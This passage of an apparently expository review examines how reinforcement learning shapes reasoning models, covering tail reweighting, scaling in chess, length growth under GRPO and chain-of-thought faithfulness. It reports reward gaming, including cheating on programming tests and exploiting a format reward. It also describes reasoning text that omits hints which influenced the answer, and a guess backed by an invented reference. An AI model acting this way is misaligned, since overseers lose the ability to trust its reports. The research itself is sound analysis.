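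The ambiguity disappears in longer problems. With 20 steps, the base model's chance of success is about the same as the random model's in the earlier calculation of first successes, so 5.3 million attempts would almost certainly produce no correct solution. If training raises success on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about a third of the time. In practice this is discovery, although the model has only learned to perform familiar steps more reliably.

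A model can't learn from a 20-step problem that never earns it a reward, so it has to practise on shorter problems that use the same steps. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this with four artificial systems of algebra, based on integers, a three-part cipher, a knitting notation and the Rubik's Cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 GRPO training steps on single operations only, using 3,200 examples from each system. They tested the models on 800 problems that required two to five operations.

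After training, the models could solve some of the multi-step problems that they couldn't solve before. Their success rates on these problems also followed the product of their success rates on the individual steps fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that practice on easy problems can make harder ones solvable. The models are unlikely to have solved the problems from memory because the team made up the notation, though the underlying mathematics isn't new to a language model.

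The experiment is also quite favourable to the method, because the researchers had already divided the problems into suitable steps, and even the longest problems had only five. In a difficult proof, choosing the next step may be harder than carrying it out, and researchers cannot supply practice problems for an idea that no one has had yet. Some skills also got worse, including some of the single operations the models had practised. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to training that maximises the average reward.

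### A test in chess

Shen and colleagues studied chess models from pretraining through reinforcement learning. Chess suits such a study because strong programs can evaluate any move, and the researchers know exactly which games the models have seen. They pretrained models in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess.

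The models then learned to write chains of thought made entirely of chess moves, ending with a choice of the best line. To produce examples, the team sampled possible continuations from one of its own pretrained models and arranged them as a tree, so that each example explores one line of play, returns to an earlier position and tries another. People therefore supplied the form of the reasoning and the correct moves, but the pretrained model generated the intermediate reasoning.

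In the final stage, Shen and colleagues trained the models with GRPO on puzzles, rewarding only complete solutions. They ran this stage from 36 starting points, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and different amounts of pretraining. They tested the trained models on 1,480 puzzles in five levels of difficulty, but left the hardest level out of the overall scores because the models rarely solved those puzzles.

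The team found a formula that predicts how well a model performs after reinforcement learning. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens, and *C* the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. Then pass@1 is approximately

$$R(C, N, T) = f(L) + g(N, T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves it hasn't seen, and *C*ref is a fixed reference amount of computing power. The first term is the model's score at that reference amount. The second term adds the same number of points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and *g* determines how many.

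Better pretraining both puts a model ahead at the start and helps it learn faster from rewards. Models that predicted human moves better also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning (rank correlation 0.93 to 0.99). Models that had seen more games improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (correlation 0.84). The number of parameters had a smaller effect on this rate of improvement.

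The formula describes only the part of training when a model is improving steadily. It can't hold forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues saw the gains shrink when stronger models approached the limit of an easy test.

Reward training does little for a weak model, while extra pretraining helps a strong one less and less. The best share of computing power for reinforcement learning therefore grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% in the 20-million-parameter model. The team's formula puts the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice.

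These shares are for pass@1. The pass@16 results look much more like Yue's. In the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of reinforcement learning and then slowly. In the larger models, it stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same computing power for more pretraining would often have raised pass@16 more.

### Correct moves from the tail

To investigate the flat curves, Shen and colleagues measured the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over 128 chains of thought per puzzle. The change was only moderately well described by raising every probability to the same power, as Karan and Du's sampling method does and as would be expected if training simply sharpened the model's preferences. Training did sharpen preferences on average, but by very different amounts in different positions.

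On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's three most likely moves. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, which the team calls tail discovery. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move in the top three while the correct move stayed outside. The team thinks this mixture explains why pass@1 can rise without a consistent rise in pass@16.

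Tail discovery does change the model's choices, but the moves it finds weren't entirely absent before. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so choosing at random would give each one a probability of about 3%. A move with a probability of 5% would have a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. The comparison is also with a model already fine-tuned on worked examples, so it doesn't show what the pretrained model would have done.

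Small probabilities matter more in a puzzle with several moves. If the solution contains two moves that each have a 5% chance, the model finds both only about once in 400 attempts, and a group of 16 attempts would contain a success about 4% of the time. Raising the chance of each move to 50% would raise the chance of finding both to 25%. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the same multiplication, which shows how changes to single moves can make a whole solution practical.

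After training, the models also considered more alternatives and better moves in their chains of thought, including better replies for the opponent, but they didn't look further ahead. They still struggled to find lines of more than five moves. Reinforcement learning evidently helped them choose among short lines more than it helped them calculate long ones, which is a limitation if discovery matters most in long reasoning.

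The team repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on mathematical text. They took 14 versions of the model, trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Again, versions with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, and those with more pretraining improved faster. But the team measured only pass@1 here, so the evidence for tail discovery comes only from chess.

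### Changes inside the model

Some researchers have looked for new abilities in a model's internal activity. They use sparse autoencoders or similar tools to look for features that respond to things such as arithmetic operators or the start of a new step. If training creates an ability, it might create new features too.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared a base model with two trained versions, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other with rewards. Fine-tuning produced many features strongly specific to that model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed how strongly the model used features it shared with the others. The results were similar for Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

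This fits elicitation, but it doesn't rule out discovery. Features are more like words than sentences, so a model could combine the ones it already has into a new solution. For example, it could learn to solve the multi-step problems above by becoming reliable at familiar operations, which need not involve a new feature.

Du and colleagues followed the same set of features through 13 saved versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training changed the model gradually, and mainly in its last layers. Many of the features it strengthened were for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical expressions. Artificially boosting such features in the untrained model recovered around 80% of the improvement from training, by the paper's estimate.

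Most of that improvement was in formatting. The reward required the answer to appear in a set format, which the model used in 9% of its answers before training and 53% afterwards. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, well within the margin of error, so the experiment provides little evidence about how reasoning improves.

The team's test of newly solved problems is more relevant. They took a mathematical base model of the same size and found 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then gave the base model 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once.

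| Attempts by the base model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

Here reward training clearly made existing solutions more reliable. But the problems were easy for judging whether it also produces new ones, since they came from a test of school mathematics and the base model already solved them in almost a quarter of its attempts. With only 29 problems, the rule of thumb that Wang, Li and colleagues use also allows for up to about 10% of newly solved problems being out of the base model's reach. The result is even weaker evidence about Olympiad problems that a base model fails hundreds of times.

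Other results from the same study suggest that the gain on harder problems comes from more than formatting. Putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt raised its GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. A better prompt therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on the easier test but little more than a third of it on the harder one.

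Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Disabling them in the trained model reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while disabling a set of formatting features had almost no effect. Yet activating the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained through training. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model. Training may therefore have added the ability to keep a calculation going, rather than the features themselves, which the base model already had.

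*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports features that emerge during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems. They found 35 features that emerged only with training on hard problems, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones.

The paper describes the features from hard problems as qualitatively new, but its method can't establish that the base model lacked them. The researchers identified the features in a fully trained model, then counted one as emerging if its link with words typical of reasoning grew stronger over time. A feature could meet this test even if it was already present in the base model, where it was either inactive or active on other words.

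Gaining more features didn't make a model better either. Training on hard problems alone produced by far the most new features but improved the models least. On MATH-500, for example, the model trained on hard problems scored 65.0%, compared with 72.2% for one trained on all problems. Many of the features that hard problems strengthened were superficial, such as those that respond to the letters labeling points in geometry.

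### Conditions that favour discovery

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes according to how close the base model is to the desired behaviour. Their argument is theoretical, with no experiments, but it helps explain why studies of reward training reach different conclusions.

| Regime | What the base model can do | What training can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Often behaves as desired, and good examples exist | Imitation or reward makes the behaviour reliable |
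| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but within a practical number of attempts | Reward makes rare successes common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Rarely gets through a series of unlikely steps | Reward can help if something else keeps promising attempts alive |
| Unsupported | Never produces the behaviour | Nothing, without new information or a different method |

Tail reweighting can look like discovery because its effect can be enormous. Li and Liu start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. If *p*₀(*y*|*x*) is the base model's probability of answer *y* to question *x*, *R* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model has probabilities

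$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by *e*^(1/β). If β is 0.1 and the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the ideal trained model is right 96% of the time. But it has learned no new solution, because the right answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other. If the base model's probability of a right answer is zero, it remains zero whatever the reward.

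On this view, the 29 GSM8K problems and many of Yue's results are cases of tail reweighting. Li and Liu think a model needs something besides a reward for the final answer to cross a barrier, such as a search that keeps several partial solutions, rewards for useful steps, or tools that provide information.

But they may underestimate what ordinary reward training can do. The formula treats each question separately, so under it a model never improves on a question that never earns it a reward. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so practice on one can change its answers to another. The models in the artificial algebra experiment improved at multi-step problems by practising single operations, with no search and no rewards for partial solutions. Ring-Zero's proposed discovery phase, if it is real, would have to work similarly.

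A model therefore seems more likely to discover new solutions when some of its training problems are just within its reach and share steps with harder ones. In the study of problem difficulty, adding harder problems to the training set almost always helped if the base model could occasionally solve them. Adding problems it had failed in all eight attempts had unpredictable effects.

The same researchers made such problems easier by supplying the answer and asking for one of the original quantities. For example, a rewritten version of the clips problem from GSM8K could give the total of 72 and ask how many clips Natalia sold in April. Training on hard problems rewritten in this way raised the score on AIME 2024 from 3.3% to 13.3%, and on another set of mathematics and science questions from 15.8% to 26.5%. The second gain is more convincing, because the AIME score rose only from one problem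 to four out of 30. Both scores measure single attempts, so they show that the rewritten problems were more useful for training, but not that the model became able to solve problems it could not solve before even with repeated attempts.

A strong base model also helps, as the chess study shows, but it must have room to improve. Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning added 10 to 15 points to the accuracy of a mathematical base model, regardless of format, but added little to versions that had already been trained further. Longer runs give practice on easier problems more time to affect performance on harder ones.

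They also give training more time to reinforce the model's mistakes. Shen and colleagues think that better results beyond pass@1 will require methods that avoid reinforcing wrong answers the model already favours and preserve a wider range of correct solutions.

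## Why trained models think longer, and what the extra time buys

R1-Zero's chain of thought grew steadily longer throughout training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this solely to "intrinsic adaptation". If so, the model learned to think longer from reward alone. But training settings can also lengthen a model's answers, whether or not the extra text is useful.

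### What a written step adds

A language model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, so it does about as much computation for an easy token as for a hard one. Within one pass, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. A calculation with too many steps that each depend on the last therefore won't fit into a single pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, that result re-enters at the first layer, and the next pass can build on it.

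For example, repeatedly squaring a number, starting with 3 and keeping only the last two digits each time, gives 9, 81, 61, 21 and 41. Each result depends on the one before. A model that writes them all down has to do only one squaring at a time, while one that answers immediately has to fit the whole sequence into its layers, which becomes impractical with larger numbers and hundreds of squarings.

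This may also explain why a row of dots didn't help in Wei and colleagues' experiment. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so it carries no result back to the first layer.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that writing intermediate steps lets transformers, the type of network behind most language models, solve more problems. If it answers immediately, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, a class called AC⁰. This class excludes even checking whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If the transformer writes *T* intermediate steps first, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* logic gates can solve. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on repeated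 squaring and other tasks that are hard to do in parallel, especially in networks with few layers.

The number of steps has to grow with the length of the question. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), steps that grow in proportion to the question's length add much more power on sequential problems than steps that grow with its logarithm, which add little. For a question of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between 1,000 steps and 10.

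These theorems describe what a network could compute with suitable parameters, which training may not find. But they give a reason why rewarding correct answers might favour longer attempts. If a problem needs many dependent steps, short attempts usually fail, so training mostly reinforces long ones.

OpenAI gave an early demonstration that accuracy rises with thinking time when it released o1-preview in September 2024. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its post on the model, included two charts in which o1's accuracy on AIME rose with computing power, used for reinforcement learning in one and for answering in the other. Both charts showed computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying it. OpenAI left the numbers off those axes, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much computing power a point of accuracy required. The charts also don't show how o1 came to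 write long chains of thought.

### Raising the limit

Until step 8,200, R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per answer. An attempt cut off at this limit usually had no final answer to check, so the limit penalized very long attempts. When DeepSeek doubled it to 65,536 tokens, some attempts that the old limit would have stopped could finish and earn a reward, while others ran longer and still failed. Both kinds of attempt raise the average length immediately, before the model has learned anything new, and the ones that earn a reward also raise accuracy.

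The jump at step 8,200 therefore contradicts DeepSeek's claim that no external change drove the growth. The growth before that step is better evidence of learning, because the limit had not yet changed.

### A bias in the formula

Liu and colleagues found another possible cause in GRPO itself. GRPO usually averages the update over each answer's tokens, which divides the answer's advantage by its length. Suppose again that 4 of 16 answers are right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The size of the update on each token then depends on how long the answer is.

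| Answer | Push per token, 500-token answer | Push per token, 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0035 | +0.0009 |
| Wrong | −0.0012 | −0.0003 |

Per token, the short answer is encouraged four times as strongly as the long one when both are right, and discouraged four times as strongly when both are wrong. Training therefore favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. A model that often fails may write more for this reason alone.

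To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model on MATH problems with ordinary GRPO and with their own version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and omits the division by the standard deviation. At first, answers grew longer under both formulas as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had almost stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the tests much shorter. The ordinary formula therefore caused part of the growth, though answers also lengthened as the model improved.

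The problem in GRPO also appears in PPO code. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide by length, although PPO's published formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. Two of the five implementations belong to SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the growing answers in those projects support DeepSeek's explanation less than they seem to.

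Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO because right and wrong answers generally contribute equally to an update. The example above fits this, since the four right answers have a combined advantage of +6.9 and the twelve wrong ones −6.9. The paper finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

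*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, argues that hard training questions lengthen answers through this bias, because they produce more failures. But GRPO reduces the penalty for each failure as failures become more common, so their number alone doesn't explain the longer answers. Hard questions may also simply need longer solutions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) has more direct evidence. In its experiments, a simple training method produced longer answers when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

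It isn't clear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and doesn't divide by length, unlike the version in *DeepSeekMath* that Liu and colleagues analysed. If DeepSeek's software followed the printed formula, R1-Zero's answers grew for other reasons, but the printed formula may be only a shorthand.

### A loss that encourages length

Base models tend to write short answers, and Ring-Zero's developers wanted longer ones. In the first stage of training, they therefore summed the updates for all tokens without dividing by the answer's length, which gives a long correct answer more total influence than a short one. When Tang and colleagues tested both methods on their 104-billion-parameter model, answers grew considerably longer without the division but stayed the same length with it.

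This looks like the opposite of Liu's result. Apart from a constant factor, Ring-Zero's sum treats length the same way as Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues designed to stop answers from growing too long. A plausible explanation is that an update without the division follows the reward more closely, so answers grow if longer ones are right more often. Long solutions may have helped Tang's large model, which had room for up to 64,000 tokens, more than Liu's small one. Dividing by length would then have held the large model back by favouring its shortest correct answers. But this is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their data and algorithms.

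Much of the growth in the length of Ring-Zero's answers wasn't useful, even if some of it was. Tang and colleagues tracked easy questions that the model got right on the first attempt and found that its answers to these also kept getting longer, which they call "length inertia". When they doubled the length limit from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the answers became nearly twice as long but earned only slightly more reward.

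The team thinks the model learned that writing more is a safe way to collect rewards. A simpler explanation is that training didn't discourage long answers. If all 16 answers to an easy question are right, every advantage is zero, and the update doesn't favour the short ones. Habits that help on hard questions can also spread to easy ones, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

Some of the extra length was not reasoning. In one test, the format reward required markers around the reasoning but didn't require the model to stop after its answer. The model began to add endless garbled text after the answer, so its responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The team fixed this by giving credit only to answers that ended properly.

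### Paying for length

Rewarding a model for writing more does not necessarily improve its reasoning. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. They added 0.001 per token to the usual rewards of 1 for a right answer and 1 for correct formatting. The answers grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. When asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the model listed positions the two were not in until it reached the length limit.

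GRPO makes such a bonus much stronger than it looks. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right and correctly formatted, but four have 300 tokens and four have 400. Their rewards are 2.3 and 2.4. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of 0.05, which gives advantages of −1 and +1. The length bonus then has as much influence as correctness does in a group where half the answers are wrong. The experiment therefore shows that this particular bonus fails, but a bonus given only for useful steps might do better.

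Zhou and colleagues tried the length reward on an instruction-tuned model, one already trained on examples of how to respond to users, because ordinary rewards had made its answers short and its reasoning trivial. They got longer reasoning by starting from the base version instead. Its answers first became shorter, as it stopped writing web-page code, and then grew longer without any reward for length, while its score on a test of spatial understanding rose from 31.4% to 59.5%.

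This is a weak argument for longer thinking because the instruction-tuned model did no worse. With ordinary rewards and short answers, it improved from 55.6% to 66.0% on the same test. Judging which object is closer may not take many steps that build on each other, so a long chain of thought would add little.

### Returns on thinking time

Mathematics is a better place to look for the benefits of longer thinking. Ring-Zero's final model has three levels of effort, trained with limits of about 4,000, 16,000 and at least 64,000 tokens. The table includes IMOAnswerBench, a set of Olympiad problems with short answers.

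| Effort | Average tokens | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT February 2026 (%) | IMOAnswerBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 72.7 |

On AIME 2026, moving from low to medium effort adds 22 points for about 5,700 extra tokens, or 3.8 points per thousand tokens. Moving from medium to high adds 0.6 points for about 12,700 extra tokens, or 0.05 points per thousand, which is about 80 times less.

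The difference remains on a logarithmic scale, like the one OpenAI used for o1. Each doubling of thinking time adds about 12 points between low and medium effort, but less than half a point between medium and high. With 30 problems and 64 attempts at each, the total gain of 0.6 points from medium to high may also be chance.

The slowdown is partly because a model that already scores over 90% on a test has little left to gain. On HMMT February 2026, where the model has more room to improve, high effort adds 4.3 points over medium. But high effort adds only 1.9 points on IMOAnswerBench, which is even harder for this model at medium effort, so difficulty alone evidently doesn't determine whether a longer attempt will help.

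These figures are only a rough measure of how much extra thinking time helps. Tang and colleagues give one average token count per level, not one for each test. The low level may have lost points because its limit cut off some solutions, and the high level may be weaker than it could be. The team attributes this weakness to a shortage of very long training examples, and also thinks that training all three levels together made the high one worse. The model from the previous stage, which had only one level, scored 92.5% on AIME 2026.

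### When more thinking hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks where accuracy falls as models think longer. In the simplest, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and finally has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% with long reasoning. In its chains of thought, it often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

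In the controlled version, the team asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural version, it let them choose how much to reason, sampled five answers per question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the counting task fell from 70% to 30% in the natural version with five distractions, but not in the controlled version.

The natural version can't show that length causes mistakes, because a model that has already made a mistake may keep writing when it detects contradictions. The controlled version gives better evidence on whether length does harm, and its results are more mixed. With more reasoning, Opus 4 still got worse at counting, but OpenAI's o3 stayed stable and improved when the distractions were code.

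The same difference appears in logic puzzles where clues determine who belongs in which position. When the models chose how long to reason, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse in their longer answers, which often contained tests of one hypothesis after another and doubts about deductions already made. When the team set the amount of reasoning, R1 still got worse as the amount increased, but Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered.

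In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress, which made its predictions less accurate. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One describes a room in which at least two people probably share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. Models often treated this as the birthday paradox and started calculating probabilities instead of answering 1. Adding distractions tended to improve accuracy, because it made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. Long reasoning can therefore consist of applying a remembered solution to the wrong problem, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward has taught a general method.

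The team designed these tasks to make models fail, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that extra thinking time also doesn't reliably help with more ordinary questions that depend on facts. That makes sense, because a model can't derive a date it never learned in the way it derives each step of a calculation from the previous one.

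### Matching effort to difficulty

Ideally, a model would think only as long as a question requires. DeepSeek reports that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, but admits that the model still overthinks some simple ones. Other developers let the user request more or less reasoning. In Gema and colleagues' tests, Claude models accepted a maximum number of reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's models had low, medium and high settings. Models reasoned more when asked to, but the amount of reasoning was only loosely related to the amount requested.

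Ring-Zero's developers trained the model at each level of effort on questions of matching difficulty. They describe the result as adaptive, but the user chooses the level. The model has learned to work at a given level of effort, which is easier than estimating how much effort a new question needs.

If a user could tell which AIME 2026 problems Ring-Zero had failed at low effort, and repeated only those at medium effort, about 31% of the problems would need a second attempt. Average use would be roughly 2,353 + 0.31 × 8,085, or about 4,900 tokens per problem. That is 40% less than using medium effort for everything, with no loss of accuracy. The saving would be smaller if the failed problems take longer than average, and in practice users often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

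Fine-tuning Ring-Zero on its own trimmed solutions also helped shorten its answers. Tang and colleagues compared it with four other models available in 2026, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, on AIME problems that all five solved. Ring-Zero used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. The comparison leaves out problems that any of the models failed, where long attempts may be most common, but it suggests that much of the length of current models' reasoning isn't needed to reach the answer.

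### Whether the text is the reasoning

Longer thinking can explain better answers only if the model's written reasoning helps produce them. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. In the cafeteria problem from Wei and colleagues' paper, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9. If someone changes the first result to 5 and lets the model continue, a model that relies on its written steps should answer 11. If it still answers 9, it probably got the answer some other way.

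Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran tests of this kind on Claude models. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning, cut it short, reworded it, and replaced it with meaningless tokens. The models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning text in some tasks and very little in others. Where a chain of thought helped, its content probably mattered, because the benefit didn't seem to come from extra computation alone or from the exact wording. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without writing out any reasoning.

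Zhou and colleagues' instruction-tuned model is an extreme case. Asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and then answered "box". The text contains no measurement or comparison, so the comparison must have happened in the model's layers. Training still improved its accuracy, so a reward can improve answers without improving the written reasoning.

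A chain of thought can also help a model reach its answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues tested for such omissions by adding hints to prompts, such as a suggested wrong answer. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the hints in their written reasoning.

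Reasoning models do better on this test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Three reasoning models acknowledged the hint's influence much more reliably than ordinary models such as GPT-4o. Chua and Evans also present evidence that training with reward models makes answers less faithful, possibly because it rewards text for looking good to a reader.

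If they are right, R1-Zero had an advantage, since its reward depended only on the final answer and the format. In R1's last stage of training, however, DeepSeek used a reward model to judge the safety of the whole response, including the reasoning.

Thinking models' written reasoning is more reliable than other models', but it still often leaves out what influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints planted in its prompts, it mentioned them only 25% of the time. R1 did so 39% of the time. Training with rewards for correct answers at first made the reasoning more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found failures without planted hints as well. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether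 one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. Thinking models also did this, though less often than others.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in 2025 that simple hints are a poor test because a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR used clues that took work to apply, the models' reasoning almost always revealed them. The theory of serial computation predicts much the same, since a model has to write out intermediate results to solve a problem with many dependent steps, but can answer an easy question no matter what it writes.

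So an Olympiad solution of several thousand tokens probably contains much, but not necessarily all, of the reasoning that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the text to track what a model is doing. A chain of thought can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor.

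## Abilities and habits that nobody trained for

Developers report that some reward-trained models write longer answers, check their work, mix languages or cheat on programming tests, although nobody set out to train these habits. Developers often call such behaviour emergent, but they may have rewarded it by accident or never checked whether the base model already did it.

A stricter test has three conditions: the training didn't directly reward the behaviour, no fine-tuning example showed it, and the trained model shows it clearly more often than the base model does with the same prompt. Reinforcement learning strengthens anything that helps produce right answers, so a behaviour counts as directly rewarded here if it would raise the reward even when the answer is wrong. Writing the reasoning between the required markers therefore fails the test. R1-Zero's reflective vocabulary, including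 its "aha moment", meets the first two conditions but is weaker on the third, because the base model already reflected fairly often.

### Ring-Zero's working habits

Tang and colleagues say that Ring-Zero's trillion-parameter model spontaneously developed five behaviours, which they call self-verification, parallel reasoning, structured formatting, context anxiety and anthropomorphism. They illustrate each with examples from the model's answers.

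In the example of self-verification, the model calculated the volume of liquid 2 feet deep in a horizontal cylindrical tank 20 feet long and 8 feet in diameter. It used both integration and the standard formula for a slice of a circle. Both methods gave 320π/3 − 80√3 cubic feet, or about 197. This was a real check, since a mistake in the integral would probably have made the results differ. The model introduced the formula with "Looking up similar problems", but Tang and colleagues describe no search tool, so the formula presumably came from pretraining.

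In parallel reasoning, the model tries several methods within one answer and settles on a result when they agree. Despite the name, the methods come one after another in the text. In the team's example, a bride stands at the entrance of a church while her father hands her 10 red and 10 white roses in random order. She takes a step towards the church for each red rose and a step away for each white one, and the model must find the probability that she enters. It answered 10/11, which is right if one step past her starting point takes her inside.

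However, the model began its answer by assuming that she had to get ten steps ahead. That would require the first ten roses to be red, which has a chance of 1 in 184,756. The model evidently changed its reading of the question, so trying another approach may have corrected the answer.

Structured formatting means the model divides its answers under headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2". Tang and colleagues stress that its only formatting instruction was to reason step by step, but that instruction strongly hints at numbered steps. They also take the headings as a sign that the model plans each step before writing it. Textbooks and online tutorials use the same headings, so the model could equally be following a convention. Replacing one heading with another and checking whether the next step changes would at least show whether the headings guide the reasoning.

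The team uses the term "context anxiety" for when a model nears its length limit, breaks off a long solution and guesses. In the example, the model had to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal. It abandoned a systematic count, citing "the time I've invested and the ambiguity", and guessed 20. The correct answer is 110, because every triangle needs the diagonal, a horizontal line and a vertical line, and 110 of the 121 possible pairs of horizontal and vertical lines form a triangle with the diagonal. The model then supported its guess with a "reference to a similar problem", which it had no evident way of finding.

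The reward is enough to explain this habit. Training gave one point for a right answer and one for the correct format, so an attempt that hit the limit got nothing, while a finished attempt with a wrong answer still got the point for format. If the model never solves a problem, but half of its 16 attempts end with a guess and the other half hit the limit, the guesses have an advantage of +1 and the unfinished attempts −1. Training therefore encourages the model to guess even though every guess is wrong, so context anxiety fails the first condition of the test.

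The remaining behaviour, anthropomorphism, consists of remarks such as "brain fart" and "nailed it". In one answer, the heading "Genius Idea" introduces a plan to flip one row and one column of a 100 × 100 chessboard. Tang and colleagues suspect that these remarks come from internet forums in the pretraining data. They are probably right, since such remarks seem unlikely to improve an answer.

As with self-checking, Tang and colleagues don't report how often the base model showed the behaviours on this list, and they don't give figures for the trained model either. A few chosen examples can show that a behaviour occurs, but not that training made it more common.

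The team may also have rewarded some of these habits without meaning to. When the training problems became too hard for a simple program to mark, the team used a Qwen chat model to judge whether each response was correct by comparing it with the reference answer. If neat headings and announced checks sometimes led the model to accept a wrong answer, then training directly rewarded those habits. Tang and colleagues don't report testing for this.

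Their best evidence is still that only the 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward for structure and self-checking. But the larger model may not have needed one because its base model already had these habits. Figures for the base model would have shown whether it did.

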